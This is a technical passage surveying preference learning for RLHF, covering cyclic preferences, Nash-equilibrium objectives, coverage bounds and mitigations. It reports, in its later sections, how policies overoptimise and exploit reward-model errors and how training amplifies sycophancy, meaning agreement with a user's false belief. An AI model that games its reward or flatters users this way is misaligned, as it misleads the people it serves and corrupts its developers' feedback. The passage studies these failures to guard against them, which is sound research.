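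They also built four datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, where an AI system rates responses on several criteria. They chose the winners of different pairs by different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another, and kept the triples that formed cycles. The embedding model predicted 100% of the choices on all four datasets, while the ordinary reward model predicted 50% to 62.9%. A single score can match at most two of the three choices in each cycle, or 67%. The datasets had only 216 to 363 examples each, and the test pairs came from the training dataset. The experiment confirms that embeddings can learn cycles, but it can't show how often people's preferences form them, because every example was selected to be a cycle.

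### Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with classification

Sun and colleagues drop the Bradley-Terry loss but keep the single score. They treat each response as a separate example labelled "won" or "lost", train an ordinary classifier, and use its log-odds as the reward. Developers can then use standard tools such as gradient-boosted decision trees.

The classifier still can't represent a cycle. For a fixed list of responses, its best score for each response is the log-odds of that response's win rate against the responses it was compared with. In the 70% example, A, B and C win 70%, 50% and 30% of their comparisons, so their scores are 0.85, 0 and −0.85. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order with smaller gaps. The classifier also counts a win over a weak response as much as a win over a strong one, while the Bradley-Terry loss would correct for the difference.

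Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, using labels from existing reward models with simulated errors added. They then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how highly the labelling model scored that pick. Classification generally did better, but the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Because the labels came from models that give each response a single score, the experiments compare ways of learning from noisy labels and don't measure how much worse single-score models fit human choices.

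### More data and unidentified types

A single score lets a developer infer A over C from A over B and B over C, while an unrestricted pairwise model has to learn each pair separately. For N fixed responses, the VC dimension rises from at most N − 1 with a single score to N(N − 1)/2 without one. With 1,000 responses, it rises from 999 to 499,500, so the number of comparisons needed in the worst case grows about 500-fold. An embedding with d coordinates has a VC dimension between these, on the order of Nd. Neural networks share information between similar responses, so the actual increase in comparisons may be much smaller.

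Mixture models also can't identify the types of annotator in a pool from pairwise preferences alone and need rankings of at least three responses, according to a result by Qin and colleagues reported in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026). For example, suppose half of one pool ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while a second pool is split evenly between A, C, B and B, C, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both pools, but the compromise that everyone ranks second is B in the first pool and C in the second.

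This doesn't reduce accuracy on pairs, because both pools have the same preference probabilities, but it matters if the developer wants to find a compromise or serve each group separately. In this example, recording which choices came from the same person would also reveal the difference.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Without a single score, developers need a new goal for training the language model. In a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so there is no best one to aim for. Munos and colleagues propose choosing a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability, by how it fares against its strongest rival:

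π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π').

Here P(π beats π') is the probability that people choose a response from π over one from π'. If two players each pick a policy to maximize their own probability of winning, one player's gain is the other's loss. With finitely many responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching.

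For a cycle with 70% majorities, the solution is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Against a rival that always writes A, this policy wins 50% of the time when it chooses A, 30% when it chooses B and 70% when it chooses C, for an average of 50%. Adding a near-copy of B changes little because the two copies share B's third, whereas the same addition moved A to the top of the Bradley-Terry ranking.

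Munos and colleagues argue that this objective suits a divided population better. In their example, one type of person prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B, and each is indifferent in the other comparisons. If the first type makes up 31% of the population and the others 34.5% each, the best Bradley-Terry reward is highest for A, and a policy that maximises it always writes A. If the first type grows to slightly more than a third, that policy switches entirely to B. The Nash policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 34.5%, 34.5% and 31%, which change only gradually as the types' shares change.

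But a Nash policy doesn't always produce varied responses. In the earlier example, where 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, it always outputs A, even though the 40% rank A last. Like other methods based on win rates, it also doesn't account for how much people care about each choice.

The experiments so far don't settle which objective works better. On a summarisation task judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large, the best of Munos and colleagues' Nash policies won 60% of comparisons with an RLHF policy, while a version trained purely against itself won 49%. They caution that the two approaches used different learned models and that they didn't aim to show that either was superior.

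Zhang and colleagues used their embeddings to train policies with two related methods and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges the responses. After the final round, these policies had raw win rates 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than policies trained with single scores. After a correction for length, their win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower, because they wrote longer responses.

### Guarantees for the Nash objective

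Munos and colleagues add a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy, and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a blend of itself and the reference. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes that the preference probabilities are known and that the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence with high probability for policies controlled by adjustable parameters, which is closer to how language models work.

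These results concern finding the equilibrium, but a developer also has to learn the preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ye and colleagues analyse this learning problem when the preference model belongs to a known finite class. This is a realizable setting, so their result isn't an agnostic guarantee.

Without that assumption, errors in the learned preferences can carry over to the policy. Suppose a policy wins at least half the time against every rival according to a learned pairwise model. Let K be that model's average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities on the training comparisons. If matches between the policy and a rival produce no pair more than C times as often as the training data contain it, the policy's true win rate against that rival is at least

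1/2 − C√(K/2).

With K = 0.005 and C = 4, the policy might win only 30% of the time. An agnostic guarantee limits only the part of K that comes from excess risk. C has no limit if a rival can produce responses that are not in the training data.

Agnostic online learning avoids the learned preference model by comparing policies directly. The developer fixes a finite list of policies and starts with an equal mixture of them. In each round, people compare each policy with the current mixture, and the algorithm described earlier gives more weight to those that do well. If the average regret is at most ε, no policy on the list beats the average of all the mixtures more than 1/2 + ε of the time. This holds even if preferences are cyclic and no reward function fits them.

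For 1,000 policies and ε = 0.05, the earlier figure of about 1,380 rounds applies if the developer knows the exact win rates. Estimating them with just one human comparison per policy in each round would take about 1.4 million comparisons, and the noise in single choices would raise that number. The guarantee also covers only policies on the list, so if they all write poor responses, the resulting policy will too.

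## Why a good average fit need not produce a good policy

An agnostic guarantee limits only a reward model's average error over the comparison distribution. A policy trained to get high scores from that model may produce responses that were rare in the comparisons. Such responses contributed little to the average, so the reward model can be badly wrong about them and still have a ranking error close to the best in its class.

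### The coverage bound

Let Q be the distribution of comparisons that involve the new policy's responses. Suppose, as in the earlier bound for Nash policies, that Q produces no comparison more than C times as often as the comparison distribution D does. Each comparison then contributes at most C times as much error under Q as under D, and adding up the contributions gives

err_Q(r) ≤ C · err_D(r).

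C is the largest density ratio between the two distributions. Suppose the training pairs come from the base policy, the language model before this stage of training, and each new pair compares a response from the trained policy with one from the base policy. Then C is the largest factor by which training has raised any response's probability. If both responses in each new pair come from the trained policy, C is the square of that factor.

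The same argument applies to the avoidable error, which is the ranking error minus the irreducible error. The earlier example had 5 points of approximation error and 2 of excess risk, so with C = 10 the avoidable error on the policy's responses could be as high as 70 points. More training comparisons can remove only the part that comes from excess risk.

In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that this multiplies a response's probability by a density ratio of N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of base responses that score no higher. Since U is at most 1, the ratio is at most N.

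Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to 0.5% of the base policy's responses and ranks all the others correctly. About 1% of random pairs contain a misscored response, so these errors add at most about 1 percentage point to the ranking error. But best-of-200 sampling picks a misscored response whenever at least one appears among the 200 draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. With 20 draws the probability is 9.5%, close to the upper bound of 10% given by the density ratio, so that bound can be nearly exact.

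### When low error still allows the worst policy

Any average error above zero, however small, can lead to a bad policy if the developer optimises against the reward model without limit. Suppose labellers would rank one response last, and the base policy writes it with probability at most ε/2. A reward model that scores this response highest and ranks all others correctly makes avoidable mistakes on at most a share ε of random pairs, but the policy that maximises its reward always writes the worst response. Language models can write so many responses that one this rare exists for almost any ε. A learner guaranteed only to come within ε of the best function in its class may return this reward model.

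A low enough average error does guarantee a correct ranking if the responses form a short fixed list and labellers see every pair often. Suppose there are ten responses, all 45 pairs are equally common, and labellers split 70 to 30 on each pair. Each misranked pair then adds 40 percentage points of error on one forty-fifth of the comparisons, or about 0.9 points overall. A model with less avoidable error than that must rank every pair correctly.

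Limiting how far the policy moves from the base policy gives another guarantee, provided each response has a true value. Suppose the learned reward differs from that value by δ on average over the base policy's responses. For any policy whose density ratio to the base policy is at most C, the average learned reward is within Cδ of the average true value. The policy that maximises the learned reward within this limit therefore has an average true value within 2Cδ of the best possible under the same limit. If the learned reward is 1 point too high on the faulty 0.5% of responses and true values run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.1 when C is 10. When C is 200, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1. The result also requires accurate scores, whereas the agnostic guarantee for ranking error concerns only their order.

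### Measurements of overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard experiment. Its title refers to optimising so hard against a reward model that the true objective suffers. Measuring this with people would take a very large number of judgements, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in their place. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

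R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. It returns to zero when d is e times as large, which means that the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

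These experiments left open how far a given amount of preference data lets a policy move. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* answers this for a simplified model in which the values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is K can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows. M comparisons also involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Together these limits give

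gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the bound and may only exploit errors in the proxy. If every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful KL budget and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

To test the prediction, the researchers used their proxies to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward over all values of N. For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The data clearly show diminishing returns, but for this proxy the √ln M and ln M fits are too close to tell apart. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. The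 researchers used the gold scores to find the best N. A developer without gold scores would need people to judge the policy's responses at several values of N.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but most reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. A reward model that scores three responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may order them perfectly while providing almost no training signal to the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses the current policy tends to produce.

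When reward variance is low, the policy gradient is small, and Razin and colleagues prove that it can't grow quickly during training. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the outputs, and a model that ranks them all correctly is always optimal for it.

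In the main experiment, a public reward model served as the true reward for training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Five proxy rewards were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and existing UltraFeedback responses. A sixth reward ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but compressed the differences between scores. All the rewards were on a common scale.

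| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, no policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
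| True order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes over the training prompts, one proxy worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

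In another experiment, Razin and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores identify the best reward model for training. They used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, to each train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward. A low benchmark score was therefore a useful warning, but the ranking didn't reliably identify the best reward model. A benchmark gives the same ranking for every policy, while reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses change with the policy.

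### Rewarding agreement with the user

Overall accuracy also doesn't reveal which habits a policy will pick up. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy. The best policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. When β is small, Shapira and colleagues show that the policy becomes more sycophantic if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections.

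Stronger optimisation can reverse the effect on how often the policy agrees. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 10. The average correction scores 0.1, so weak optimisation makes agreement more frequent. Once β exceeds about 0.39, the rare high-scoring corrections gain so much probability that the policy agrees less often than the base policy.

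Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two groups of responses, so some of the gap in scores may reflect style.

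If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the labellers' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correction. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses where the two have opposite signs. Responses A and B agree with the user, C and D correct the user, and the base policy produces them with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, respectively.

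| Comparison | Labellers who choose the first response |
|---|---|
| A over B | 49.1% |
| A over C | 41.4% |
| A over D | 12.6% |
| B over C | 35.6% |
| B over D | 98.0% |
| C over D | 5.6% |

The average log-odds, weighted by how often the base policy writes each response, favour agreement by 0.32 because B beats D almost unanimously. But the best Bradley-Terry fit can't match that win without fitting the other pairs worse, and it gives B less than a 60% chance of beating D. As a result, its average reward is 0.066 lower for agreeing responses than for corrections, so weak optimisation makes the policy agree less often.

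That outcome happens to be desirable, but switching the labels "agree" and "correct" makes it harmful. The average log-odds then favour correction while the reward favours agreement, and with β = 10 the share of agreeing responses rises from 40% to about 67%. However, near-unanimous pairs weigh heavily in the average log-odds. With the original labels, labellers choose the agreeing response in only 48% of comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction, so the fitted reward matches the majority of individual choices. Whether it misrepresents the labellers depends on whether the developer wants it to preserve the average log-odds or the average choice frequency.

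### Reward models and DPO with limited classes

DPO has no separate reward model that could misdirect the policy, because it treats a multiple of ln(π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)) as the reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with methods that train a separate reward model, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They assume that people choose according to a true Bradley-Terry reward, and judge each policy by that reward minus the KL penalty. Here, a reward class is misspecified if it lacks the true reward, and a policy class is misspecified if it lacks the best policy.

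| True reward in the reward class | Best policy in the policy class | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | Separate reward model, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either one; equal if both classes can express the same rewards |

If only the policy class is too small to contain the best policy, a separate reward model still learns the true reward, and the developer can look for the available policy with the highest true reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead picks the policy whose implied reward best fits the training comparisons, and this policy may have a lower true reward. If only the reward class is too small to contain the true reward, the reward model loses information that the policy could have learned directly from the comparisons.

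Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, matched these predictions. The separate reward model did better when half the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained. DPO also did better when both were restricted, but the reward model was restricted more than the policy. In practice, the policy can be much larger than the reward model. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as its reward model.

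Shi and colleagues argue that DPO has a harder task than reward learning when data is limited. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a DPO policy must also learn how good the possible continuations are at each word. In a two-word example with n comparisons and d features, of which only k affect the reward, the reward model's error shrinks like (k ln d)/n and DPO's like d/n. They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of features are enough for an effective reward model. With 4,096 features, DPO would then need 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons as the reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires a search over subsets of features, and the practical method they analyse has a slower guaranteed rate.

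None of these comparisons apply if preferences are cyclic, since there is then no true reward.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to ask labellers about the policy's new responses, so that the training distribution matches the policy again. In the best-of-200 example, only about 1% of the original pairs compared a faulty response with a sound one. If the developer draws both responses from the best-of-200 policy, 46% of pairs do, so labellers quickly expose the fault. But the next round of training changes the policy again and may lead it to another fault.

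In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, replacing all the old pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback responses from 76.2% to 63.0%. A mixture with 75% new pairs kept nearly all of the gain and reached 73.2% on UltraFeedback.

Collecting new comparisons during training helps with some kinds of misspecification but not others. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons from the current policy, can outperform both ordinary DPO and training with a separate reward model when the reward and policy classes have the same limits. When only the policy class is too small, they construct a case where online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to improve it.

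A developer who can't collect new labels can give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's responses. This corrects the average but makes it noisier. Matching comparisons between a best-of-200 response and a base response requires weights so uneven that 100,000 old comparisons carry about as much information as 1,000 new ones.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to responses on which the reward model has training data, but it restores coverage only on average. A policy can have a small KL divergence and still make a few rare responses far more likely. The faulty 0.5% of responses can make up half the policy's output at a divergence of about 2, and 18% at a divergence of 0.5.

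A limit on KL divergence differs most from a density-ratio limit when faults are very rare. If one response in a million is faulty, best-of-200 sampling picks a faulty one at most 0.02% of the time. Its KL divergence is at most about 4.3, by the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, but another policy with that same divergence could write faulty responses about 36% of the time. The penalty also has a drawback, because a smaller K lowers the largest possible gain in true reward, according to the bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

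### Pessimistic scores and robust losses

A pessimistic method lowers a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. Suppose the true value of each response lies within u(x, y) of its learned score, and the policy maximises the score minus u. This lowered score never exceeds the true value and falls short of it by at most 2u. The resulting policy is therefore worse than any other policy by at most the average of 2u over that other policy's responses. The training data only have to cover the responses of one good policy, not every response that optimisation might find.

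According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, given adequate coverage. Their analysis assumes that the true reward is linear. The agnostic guarantee limits only the average error, so it provides no bound on the error for each response.

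Developers often use several reward models, called an ensemble, and estimate uncertainty from how much their scores differ. If three models score a response 5, 1 and 0, taking the lowest score removes the advantage the 5 would have given it. But if all three learned the same preference for length from the same data, they all make the same mistake, and the ensemble doesn't remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate the exploitation of reward errors.

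A developer can instead train the reward model with a robust loss, which accounts for shifts in the comparisons. If the density ratio between the shifted and training distributions can be as high as C, the worst possible average error equals the average over the 1/C of comparisons with the highest error, so the developer minimises that average. With C = 200, these are the worst 0.5% of comparisons. Minimising this loss restores the guarantee for every policy within the limit, but it is difficult to do with ordinary preference data. When labellers are divided, the worst 0.5% may consist entirely of minority choices, and the developer needs repeated labels, or groups of similar comparisons, to distinguish these choices from real faults in the model.

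When developers know the fault, they can correct it directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base policy's level. They didn't test this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors too.
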